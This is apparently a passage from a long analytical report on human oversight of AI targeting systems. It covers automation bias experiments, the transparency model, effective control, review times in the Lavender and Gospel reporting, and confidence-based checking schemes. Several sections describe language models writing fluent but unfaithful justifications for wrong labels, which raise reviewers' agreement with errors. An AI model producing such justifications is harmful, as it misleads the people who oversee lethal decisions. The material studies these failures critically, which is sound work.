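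People may be warier of a machine's moral advice than of its factual advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant mentioned following the AI blindly, though people don't always notice what has influenced them. A targeting screen can blur the distinction between factual and moral advice, because a recommendation to strike combines the claim that a vehicle is a launcher with the judgement that destroying it is worth the risk to families nearby.

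The cadet experiment and the larger survey varied only who the adviser was and how well tested it was said to be, not the interface. Holbrook and colleagues varied how the adviser was presented, which is a small part of a targeting interface. Students reversed their answers no more often when the robot stood in the room than when it appeared in a projection. Online, people reversed 67.9 percent of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed, 68.9 percent when a talking machine did, and 65.1 percent when the disagreement came in a text box. Making the adviser look less human would therefore do little to reduce overreliance in a task like this.

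*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* reports an experiment that Cummings and Guerlain ran while designing a screen for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. They gave each of 64 students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to choose which missile to send to a target that had just appeared. In one trial, the table showed only the missiles that could reach the target and the time left to decide. In the other, it also had circles, shaded from white to black, that rated how well each missile suited the target. For half the students, the top-rated missile was the wrong choice because of intelligence that the rating algorithm could not take into account.

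The circles made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Students whose table recommended the wrong missile made more errors than those whose table recommended the right one. The wrong recommendation may have caused those errors, but a problem with conflicting intelligence may also just have been harder, and Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect. They chose to let the software find the missiles that could reach a target and to leave the ranking out of their next prototype.

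They also describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who got accurate advice did better than pilots who got none, but those who got wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the current situation rather than recommend an action. For T-114, a screen designed this way would show each weapon's arrival time and the houses within its blast radius, without ranking the jet first.

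### Design choices that change reliance

One way to make operators think for themselves is to hide the model's label until they have given their own answer. The cadet experiment, the public survey and Holbrook's experiments all did this in every scored round, so their results don't show how much it helps. It isn't enough by itself, since Holbrook's participants still gave up most of the answers that the robot disputed. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that forced people to think reduced overreliance on AI when planning healthy meals, but they don't give the size of the effect. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or giving advice only on request.

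Unaided looks could add a lot of time. If each takes one minute, reviewing the 180 proposals in the earlier example would take three hours longer. An unaided look also makes no sense during a search, when people look at a piece of video only because the model detected something in it. It would fit better at the vetting stage, where a second person could first see the picture of T-114 without the label "rocket launcher". The system could then record how often the label changed that person's mind, and in which direction.

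Pre-selected answers and one-click acceptance, by contrast, make agreeing easier than disagreeing. If "approve" is already highlighted, an operator can agree by pressing a key. If a rejection also requires a written explanation, a tired operator has another reason to approve. None of these experiments tested either feature, so their effect on targeting errors is unknown. Having operators choose between two equally prominent buttons instead might add only three seconds per proposal, or nine minutes over 180 proposals.

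In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, then changed his mind and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. He could see little about why the software had flagged them.

This is a secondhand account of one man's experience and includes no error rate, so he may have been right to accept nearly everything. It does suggest that he had no good way of knowing whether he was right. His change in attitude also fits the idea that people check a system less as they come to trust it, though having too little time for each target could have had the same effect.

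Requiring operators to give reasons has better support. Cummings describes another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people in a flight simulator had to justify their strategies and results. They made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. Cummings gives no figures for the improvement or for the extra time. Thirty seconds of typing per proposal would add an hour and a half to the review of the 180 proposals.

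The form of the requirement probably matters. Skitka's participants had to account for what they did, which is more demanding than choosing "matches imagery" from a menu. The system could ask operators which observation would most likely change their mind, such as a pipe sticking out of the load. To save time, it could ask this for only a random tenth of approvals, as long as operators don't know in advance which ones.

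A developer can also mix in test cases, which look like ordinary proposals but have known answers. If one genuine proposal in 200 is wrong, and one record in 20 is a test with a wrong label, the operator will meet an error about once in 18 records, often enough for checking to remain a habit. None of these studies measured whether test cases improve decisions, though Lyell and Coiera's finding gives some reason to expect that they do.

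Making one case in 20 a test adds about 5 percent to the work. Over 20 tests, the careful reviewer in the earlier example would catch about 16 and the hasty one about 4, so the results would also show who is really checking. The tests need to include genuine launchers as well, or operators could score well by rejecting everything. The software must make it impossible for a test record to reach a weapon.

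### Training and design

Kahn and colleagues call automation bias "primarily a human factors and training issue". Human factors include screen design, so this may not mean that training matters more than design. Their experiment could not show that anyway, because every participant used the same screen and they did not randomise the training.

Other evidence on training against automation bias is mixed. Cummings cites one study that supports it and another with conflicting results. Training can also increase the bias, as it did when the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the software.

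The evidence that design matters is somewhat more direct, because researchers changed what people saw or had to do and measured the result. But the Tomahawk experiment tested students on a paper mock-up, and the experiment on justifying decisions tested a rule about accountability as much as a screen. The participants in the icing study were pilots, and wrong advice made them perform worse despite their professional training. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits, likewise concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. CSET also blames many harmful incidents on users' misunderstanding of their systems, and recommends qualification standards for users.

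This evidence shows that good training does not make up for a bad screen, but not that design matters more than training. An armed force could compare the two by giving trained and untrained operators the same records. Half of each group would accept the system's label with one click, and half would give their own answer before seeing the label. The comparison might also show that the effect of each depends on the other. For example, a cadet who has learned to ask how well tested a system is can use that lesson only if the screen accurately shows how well the system has been tested.

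## Explanations of the machine's advice

The artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" had little information about why the software had flagged each target. A developer could have shown him sources, a description of how the model worked or a written justification. The term "explanation" covers all three, but they help answer different questions.

Sources are the material a record is based on. For T-114 they are the drone video, the radar data and the four-year-old database entry on the depot. A reviewer can open them and form an opinion without knowing anything about the model.

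A process account describes how the software reached its output. For a program that ranks weapons, it might list the factors in the ranking and their weights. For a computer-vision model, it is often a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture that most influenced the label. If the model labels an object as a vehicle but the brightest patch lies on a nearby shed, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the label.

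A written justification is an argument that the output is correct, and a language model can now write one in seconds. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such text describes why an answer is right, which is not necessarily how the model arrived at it. Suppose the vision model labelled T-114 a launcher because of the shape of its shadow. A language model that received only the label and the record might write about "a long tubular load on a heavy chassis". That is true of the vehicle, but it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the process that produced the label, because the language model had no access to that process.

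### The transparency model

US Army researchers drew up a scheme for what software should show its operator, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT. It applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting) to the software itself, which it calls the agent. At level 1 the operator can see what the agent is doing or proposing, at level 2 why, and at level 3 what it expects to happen and how sure it is. For the weapon recommendation on T-114, the screen might show this:

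| Level | Question | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does the agent propose? | The jet with the large bomb |
| 2 | Why? | Ranked by time, distance and fuel; jet 6 minutes away, drone 15; harm to nearby houses not included |
| 3 | What does it expect, and how surely? | Strike in 5 to 8 minutes; 61 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher; no estimate of damage to the houses |

Level 2 shows that the ranking leaves out the houses, which may be enough to make someone ask about the smaller missile.

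Experiments on transparency have often put one person in charge of several unmanned vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants directed a mixed group of vehicles through a computer interface. For every mission, an agent recommended a top plan and a second one. Mercado and colleagues had every participant work at three levels of transparency, and studied performance, trust and workload. The second plan also makes the experiment useful for studying explanations, because an explanation should help an operator see when the top plan is the wrong one.

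A separate paper with nearly the same title, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), evaluated a vehicle-management interface built on the SAT model. Operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface when it showed uncertainty, although they seemed to find it less usable. As with Fay's submarine displays, people may have been helped more by the design they liked less. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen, Barnes and colleagues found that adding uncertainty to the display did not raise trust further. They also concluded from participants' own ratings that more transparency need not increase workload.

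These results are encouraging for planning software. The reasons for its plans are fairly easy to display because a programmer chose the factors it uses. An image classifier relies on millions of learned parameters instead of a list of chosen factors. To provide level 2 for the label "rocket launcher", a developer therefore has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

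### The case for explaining

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, argue that military users need explanations more than most people do. An office worker who uses the same program for a year learns where it goes wrong. In a coalition operation, an analyst may have to use an ally's software for the first time, over a poor network, on data unlike its training data, while the enemy tries to deceive it. Nobody has time to label enough new data to retrain the software. The analyst therefore has to decide case by case how far to trust the output, and Tomsett and colleagues think this requires both an explanation and an estimate of uncertainty.

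They also argue that the model's task usually differs from the analyst's. A vision model learns to sort vehicles by type, while the analyst wants to know what threat the vehicles pose. The model may treat two vehicles with very different weapons as similar, and an explanation that highlights the features it used could reveal this.

Their example is a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles from a camera feed. The analyst opens the explanation for one label and sees that the model relied mainly on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on all its vehicles, so they conclude that the label may be wrong. A second vehicle then appears in a pattern that was not in the training pictures. An explanation alone could mislead here, because the features it highlights may mean nothing when the model has not learned the pattern. With a warning that the picture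 is unfamiliar to the model, the analyst would know to disregard the label.

The example works because the analyst knows something about camouflage that the model does not. It also assumes that the explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring this is a serious problem for neural networks. Many methods for explaining a network after it has been trained are hard to validate, and some fail basic sanity checks. One check scrambles the network's learned parameters and generates the heat map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have shown what the network had learned. Some researchers conclude that only models simple enough to read directly should be used for high-stakes decisions, but neural networks do much better on images and video, which are most of what a targeting cell looks at.

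The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. It says that research still needs to be done on whether uncertainty estimates make explanations more useful. Puscas is warier, noting that dashboards meant to explain an AI system add complexity, which can compromise human control.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, is the largest military study of explanations. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. "Explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract,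 led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias and stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

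The participants seem to have received something simpler than the heat maps that "explainable AI" may suggest. A reader of the paper who commented on Schneier's post says that the second experiment's scenarios included three points of source data. If so, the experiment supports showing sources but doesn't test explanations of how the machine reached its advice.

The results also measure approval rather than accuracy. Suppose soldiers approve 70 percent of strikes proposed by human officers and 55 percent of those proposed by software, and a more detailed explanation might raise the second figure to 70 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the extra approvals were of real military targets. If the software was less accurate than the officers, the original gap was sensible and the explanation removed it. Automation bias could also go unnoticed in this comparison, because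 people who trusted officers and software equally, and both too much, would show no gap.

The finding also may not show how people behave in a war. The same comment thread quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign. Reports suggested that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wonders whether soldiers in an experiment were more careful because they knew that researchers were watching. They may also have had fewer cases to review. A typical reading speed of 240 words a minute allows about 80 words in 20 seconds, so a long explanation would make no difference to an operator working at that pace.

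### Justifications written by language models

The best evidence on machine-written justifications comes from ordinary factual questions. In August 2024 Kim and colleagues asked 320 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions online, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They analysed the responses of 308. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether a paragraph of explanation followed it, and whether it came with three clickable sources.

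To produce the paragraphs, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a fluent argument for each. These paragraphs cannot describe how ChatGPT reached an answer, because the researchers had chosen the answer beforehand. The researchers note that the paragraphs were similar in nature to what ChatGPT wrote when asked only the question.

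| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Would ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong | Minutes spent when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% | 0.89 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% | 1.05 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% | 1.39 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, even though participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. When a wrong answer came with both an explanation and sources, people agreed with it nearly as often as when it came with neither, so the explanation seems to have removed most of the sources' benefit.

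When Theta's wrong answer came with a paragraph of explanation, the share of people who would have asked it a follow-up question fell by more than half. This drop may matter even more for targeting, because a reviewer who is unsure about T-114 can ask for a view from the side, and that request is often the best chance of catching an error.

Whether explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the machine is right and on what each error costs. Take the utilities given earlier for T-114. Striking instead of holding gains 15 units if the vehicle is a launcher and loses 40 if it is a lorry. Suppose that Theta's explanations had the same effect on strikes as on trivia, raising agreement with right proposals by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6. If a share p of the proposals is right, the average gain per proposal is

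0.110 × 15 × p − 0.046 × 40 × (1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above about 53 percent. The classifier in the earlier example was right in half of its 180 proposals, which is just below that threshold. Sources would help at any value of p, because they moved people in the right direction both times.

The calculation does not include the extra time that sources take. They added about 11 seconds per answer when the answer was right and 30 when it was wrong. If half of 180 proposals were wrong, sources would add about an hour of work. A targeting cell could well decide that the extra hour is worthwhile, but a commander who wants the list by noon may not allow it.

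Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People relied less on wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. Newer language models probably contradict themselves less often, which would remove a useful warning sign unless their answers improve as much.

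The participants who used Theta were not soldiers, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The researchers also chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants agreed more with Theta's wrong answers than with its right ones. For these reasons, the exact percentages will not apply in a military headquarters. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, since Kim and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which explanations also increased reliance on wrong advice. The study's sources were also real and mostly accurate, so a targeting database with outdated entries would offer less protection.

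### A wrong nomination, explained twice

Suppose that T-114 is in fact a lorry carrying pipes. The model has given "rocket launcher" a well-calibrated score of 0.61, and the interface adds a paragraph by a language model:

"The vehicle carries a long tubular load on a heavy chassis, consistent with a rocket launcher. It is parked at an army vehicle depot and could reach the northern road within minutes."

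A reviewer can't easily fault any of this. The load is long and tubular because it consists of pipes. The reference to the depot comes from the 2022 database entry, but the paragraph leaves out the date. Any lorry could reach the northern road.

Evidence should change a reviewer's mind only if it is more likely under one explanation of the scene than under the other. The language model started from the label, so it would have written much the same paragraph whether the object was a launcher or a pipe lorry. The probability of a launcher should therefore stay at 61 percent, and with the utilities above, the commander should hold fire. But a commander who treats the paragraph as independent evidence favouring a launcher by even 1.7 to one will reach the 73 percent needed for a strike.

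Now the developer replaces the paragraph with a photograph of the yard, dated eleven days ago. It shows stacks of steel pipe and a flatbed lorry about as long as T-114. Suppose such a photograph is six times as likely if T-114 is a lorry as if it is a launcher. The odds of a launcher then fall from 61:39 to about 10:39, a probability of 21 percent. The reviewer can also compare details in the photograph, such as the lorry's cab, with the drone video.

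This comparison somewhat favours the photograph, because it contains information that the paragraph lacks. A language model given the photograph might have written the equally useful sentence "pipes stood in this yard eleven days ago". A photograph can also mislead if its date is missing. If the file held only a 2022 picture of army lorries in the yard, an undated copy would push the reviewer towards a strike. Showing the date would give the reviewer a reason to ask for a newer picture.

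A developer who wants to keep the paragraph could require every sentence to link to a dated source and have the software delete any that doesn't. "It is parked at an army vehicle depot" would become "The database listed the shed as an army vehicle depot in 2022". The software would delete the sentence about the northern road unless someone had reported a reason to expect the vehicle there.

The language model could also explain why the label is uncertain instead of why it was chosen. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, distinguishes explanations of a verdict from explanations of the model's uncertainty about it. For T-114, an explanation of the uncertainty might read "The outline fits a launcher or a pipe lorry, and nobody has confirmed the depot since 2022." This would take about half as long to read as the original paragraph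 and would give the reviewer two things to check.

The interface could also show the case for a different answer. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant built on a language model generated ten answers, each with reasons. When a user's trust was high, the assistant searched these for an argument for another answer and showed it as a counter-explanation. On a targeting screen, this would be the best argument that T-114 is a lorry. But if all ten answers are "launcher", the assistant has no counter-argument to show, and users most need one when the model makes the same mistake every time. A person on the vetting staff whose job was to argue that each vehicle was civilian could still write one.

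## Control and room to manoeuvre

A commander who hears a good argument that T-114 is a lorry must also be able to act on it. Effective control is the ability to change an outcome in practice. A commander can have the formal right to approve or refuse every strike and still have little influence on which strikes go ahead.

### What effective control requires

For effective control, a commander needs information, alternatives, time, authority and a way to stop or reverse an action, and having only four of the five is not enough.

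Suppose the commander has a veto button that never fails, but the screen shows only record numbers. The commander can cancel any strike but has no information for deciding which ones to cancel. If 90 of 180 proposals are wrong, as in the earlier example, and the commander vetoes half of the 180 at random, about half of the remaining strikes will still be wrong.

Suppose the screen shows everything anyone knows about T-114, but the commander has four seconds to act. At a typical reading speed, the commander can read 16 words in that time, which might cover the label and the location but not the date of the depot entry.

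A commander may also have plenty of time and information but only two choices, the jet with the large bomb or no strike. If the vehicle is a launcher and there are families next door, the best action may be to send the drone with the small missile, but the commander can't order it.

An operator can have the information and time to judge a proposed target but lack the authority to reject it. For example, an operator might see pipes sticking out of the load and have an hour to decide, but be under orders that let only a colonel reject a "high priority" proposal. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, discuss this as a "double bind", in which a person has a duty without enough power to carry it out.

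Finally, suppose the commander approves the strike for good reasons, but two minutes later, with the jet still four minutes away, a bus stops beside the shed. Without a working abort, the commander can only watch. The commander can reverse the strike only before impact, by recalling the aircraft or diverting the missile.

These requirements can partly make up for one another. If the abort works until 30 seconds before impact, a commander who approves the jet has another five and a half minutes to discover a mistake. But the extra time helps little if no new information arrives.

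A headquarters can also have everything needed for effective control without any one person having all of it. On the Vincennes, several sailors could see the airliner's altitude, but Captain Rogers had the authority to fire.

### Room to manoeuvre

Room to manoeuvre is the range of different actions still open to a commander after the system has made its proposal. The number of options on the screen is a poor measure of it, because the options may be nearly identical. Five options to send the same jet with similar bombs leave less room than three options to send a jet, send a drone or take another look at the target vehicle.

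An option also counts only while someone can still carry it out. If the launcher will probably drive off in 20 minutes and the drone needs 15 to arrive, the commander has five minutes to choose the drone. A screen that lists the drone without this deadline may show an option that is no longer available.

An interface reduces the commander's room to manoeuvre when it shows only one recommended option, because staff must work out the others themselves. A locked plan can reduce it further. Suppose pairing the launcher, T-114, with the jet also books a tanker and a flight path, and any change discards the whole plan, which takes 40 minutes to rebuild. A commander who wants a smaller bomb must then accept the large one or let the launcher go. The developer may have locked the plan only to prevent accidental changes.

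Keeping rejected options on the screen gives the commander more room to manoeuvre, especially if each comes with the reason for its rejection, such as "drone: nine minutes slower". Adjustable limits also help, because a commander could set a maximum blast radius and see which weapons remain. After approval, the screen should still show the abort control and the time left to use it, and crews should test that an abort order reaches the aircraft.

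More options also take longer to read, and a jet that circles while the commander decides can't be used for another task. For a commander with three minutes, a list of twelve options could be worse than a list of three. The interface should probably show a few options that differ in kind, and always include holding fire and looking again.

### Levels of automation and meaningful human control

Douer and Meyer use a scheme by Parasuraman and colleagues that divides work with a machine into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For T-114, sensors and software acquire most of the information, a vision model and a database do much of the analysis, and an algorithm ranks the weapons. The person who approves the strike therefore chooses among the options the automated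 steps have left.

People often describe the operator's position as "in the loop" or "on the loop". A system with an operator in the loop attacks only if the operator authorises it, while a system with an operator on the loop attacks unless the operator stops it. According to Douer and Meyer, the operator can have the same influence in both arrangements if one ignores time, because in both the operator has the same information and makes the final decision.

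The difference matters a lot in a real headquarters, because people get distracted. If the phone rings while an operator is considering T-114, nothing happens to the vehicle during the call when the operator is in the loop, but the attack goes ahead when the operator is on the loop.

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term in arms-control debates for the involvement a person should have. The UN's disarmament research institute and others promote this approach, which aims to give commanders and operators enough information to make conscious decisions and the ability to intervene. Interpretations differ, however, and sometimes conflict. American policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

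A developer cannot tell from either phrase how to test a screen. Douer and Meyer warn that a person with no independent way to judge the machine's output may become a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame when the system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Effective control is easier to test, because an armed force can time a review, count the options that are still feasible and check whether an abort reaches the aircraft.

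### Measuring the human contribution

Douer and Meyer distinguish a person's role responsibility, which is the set of duties the person must answer for, from causal responsibility, which is the person's actual contribution to the outcome. They measure causal responsibility with entropy, a quantity from information theory that describes how hard something is to predict:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible answer. Entropy is 0 if the answer never varies and 1 if it is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. If X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's classification, then

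responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in the person's decisions once the machine's classification is known. A score of 1 means the classification doesn't help predict the decision, and a score of 0 means it predicts the decision perfectly.

In the earlier example, the classifier labelled 180 of 1,000 candidates military and the other 820 not military. If nobody attacks any of the 820, the score depends on how many of the 180 proposals the approver accepts.

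| Approver | Proposals approved, out of 180 | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 180 | 0% |
| Rejects one | 179 | 1% |
| Hasty reviewer | about 160 | 14% |
| Careful reviewer | 99 | 38% |
| Rejects 81 at random | 99 | 38% |

The calculation has to include the 820 other candidates. If it covered only the 180 proposals, an approver who always agreed would make the same decision every time, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

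The last two rows show that the measure counts influence whether or not it improves decisions. The careful reviewer approves 81 military objects and 18 others, while someone who rejected proposals at random would approve about 50 of each. A low score is as ambiguous as a low rejection rate, since an approver who checked every record and found the machine right each time would also score 0. The measure also leaves out what people could have done, which is part of effective control.

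In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the measure on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who decided whether a rectangle came from a group of longer, defective items or a group of shorter, intact ones. A classification system showed its answer with a red or green light. The researchers set how well the students and the system could tell the groups apart, measured as d', and calculated how much responsibility an ideal decision-maker would take.

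| Student's d' | System's d' | Ideal responsibility | Measured responsibility | d' of student and system together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

The measured scores followed the predicted pattern, with one large exception. Students who were bad at the task and had a good system should have left nearly everything to it, but they overestimated their own ability and took too much influence over the decisions. This lowered d' from 2.3 for the system alone to 2.0 for the students and the system together.

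An armed force would be mistaken to aim for a high responsibility score. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute significantly only when they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information.

The students had up to 30 seconds for each rectangle, and no lives depended on their answers. The measure ignores time pressure and assumes that the person and the machine perform consistently. It is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show how much one commander contributed to one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) proposes further measures for past events, two of which apply to single cases.

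### How much time each proposal gets

According to Manson, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. GZERO Media reports her view that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. Her figures are for processing capacity and do not show how many targets staff reviewed or the military struck.

The targeting cell in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises had 20 people. If 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day, a shift length assumed here for illustration, they would have 14,400 minutes in total. That would allow about 14 minutes per proposal at 1,000 proposals a day, and just under three at 5,000.

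Three minutes per proposal is an overestimate unless the reviewers take no breaks, do nothing else and never look at the same record twice. If half of the 5,000 proposals arrived within three hours, reviewers who kept up would have less than a minute and a half for each of those. A single commander who had to approve all 5,000 in a 12-hour day would have under nine seconds for each.

A headquarters could also start from how long a proper check takes. If one takes ten minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 1,440 proposals a day, and 5,000 would need about 70 reviewers. If the headquarters has only 20, it can limit how many proposals reach them or leave the rest in a queue. But a launcher may fire or drive away while its record is in the queue.

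### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about hurried reviews concern the Israeli military in Gaza. Its Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) mainly suggests buildings and other objects to strike, while Lavender scores people for suspected membership of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said the number of new targets in Gaza had risen from 50 a year to 100 in a single day of the May 2021 war. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these are rates of producing targets, not of striking them.

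In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, which had listed as many as 37,000 people. In an extract reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. UPI (2024) quotes an officer who felt he had "zero added value as a human", and one who described constant pressure from superiors. Fortune (2024) cautioned that the sources were all anonymous and that it could not verify their claims.

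The officers also said the military knew that roughly one identification in ten was wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, the list would contain about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking that a target is a man would catch only the women among them. The check can't distinguish a fighter from a male civil defence worker, so on the officers' account the approvers could reject a target but had almost no information on which to base that decision.

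The Israeli military disputes this. According to UPI, a spokesman, Shoshani, told reporters that analysts had to carry out independent analysis, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander had to approve every target. In June 2024 the military described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being in it did not make someone a lawful target.

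Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also question whether a brief check was the only one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) reports their argument that tools like Lavender and the Gospel are used at a very preliminary stage, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations more carefully in a "target room".

Both accounts could be true. The officer who mentioned 20 seconds was talking about his own part, and other people may have looked at the same target later. But the military's general description of its rules doesn't show how closely staff followed them during the first weeks of the war. In these outlets' reports, neither the spokesman nor the two academics said how long the later reviews took or how many targets the reviewers rejected. If the reviewers saw only a name and the first officer's approval, they could not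 have added much to his check.

More recent reporting adds detail but does not settle the question. The Jerusalem Post relays a Washington Post account in which estimates from Lavender and other algorithms fed into the Gospel, which analysts could question. This suggests that analysts could examine the basis for a score, but the account does not indicate how often they did. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises testimony in Haaretz that reservists who had never served in intelligence were brought in to look for low-ranking targets. Untrained reviewers might miss errors even with plenty of time.

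An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. Feasibility depends on staffing and urgency. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts could finish in a day. At ten minutes each, they would need about 26 days. These figures are only illustrative, since ten minutes may be far too little to establish that someone is a fighter, but they suggest that somewhat longer checks were possible if commanders were willing to wait or assign more people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, likewise concludes that the evidence points to a greater concern with speed than with accuracy.

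Whoever sets Lavender's threshold has more influence over the target list than someone who has 20 seconds to check each name. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock says that the system scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and that everyone above an adjustable threshold becomes a target. The military, however, says that a place in the database is not enough to make someone a target. But even if the threshold only determines whom analysts review, lowering it gives them more names and less time for each.

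### Varying the checks with confidence and risk

When time is short, operators can check some proposals more thoroughly than others. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, proposes software that sets the number of human checks for each target based on the model's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk. The commander sets this tolerance with a dial, and might choose a low setting in a crowded city and a higher one when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.

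The software has three settings for human involvement. At the maximum setting, a person verifies the result of every stage. At the minimum setting, AI carries out every stage except the final authorisation, which a person always gives. The moderate setting works like the minimum one, except that a person must inspect the result if the model's confidence or the estimated risk of unintended harm does not meet a strict threshold.

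Lowrance and colleagues use fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories, to avoid sudden jumps between settings. In their example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 is half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules therefore apply, one for each combination of categories, and each has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one rule gives maximum checking (1), two give moderate (0.5 each) and one gives minimum (0), the average is 0.5 and the software chooses the moderate setting.

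If the software in the earlier illustration let 3,000 of the 5,000 proposals skip the early checks, the 20 reviewers would have about seven minutes for each of the other 2,000, instead of three. If the skipped proposals really were the safe ones, the same staff would catch more errors.

Whether high-scoring detections can safely skip the early checks depends on the model's confidence scores, which are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on pictures of exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden targets in winter. In the earlier calibration example, 20 of every 100 detections scored 0.95 were wrong, and all 20 would skip the early checks. A high-confidence label on a ten-year-old picture would skip them too.

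Lowrance and colleagues rely on the final authorisation to catch such errors. But at the minimum setting, the authorising officer receives a record that nobody has checked, and may assume that somebody has. That officer could also become the new bottleneck, since one minute for each of 5,000 authorisations would occupy seven officers for 12 hours. Lowrance and colleagues suggest sharing these decisions among several officers and headquarters, which would help with the workload, but the records would still be unchecked.

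The dial is also a problem because it combines different risks in one number. A commander who turns it up to protect troops from a launcher also accepts more danger to the families near a lorry. The interface could instead show a separate estimate of each risk, such as "about 20 of every 100 unchecked proposals will be wrong", if someone had measured the error rate.

Lowrance and colleagues have not tested the design and recommend experiments. An armed force that tried it could send a random sample of the proposals that skipped checks to a full review. If the reviewers found many more errors than the scores implied, the force could restore the checks.

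### Setting limits beforehand

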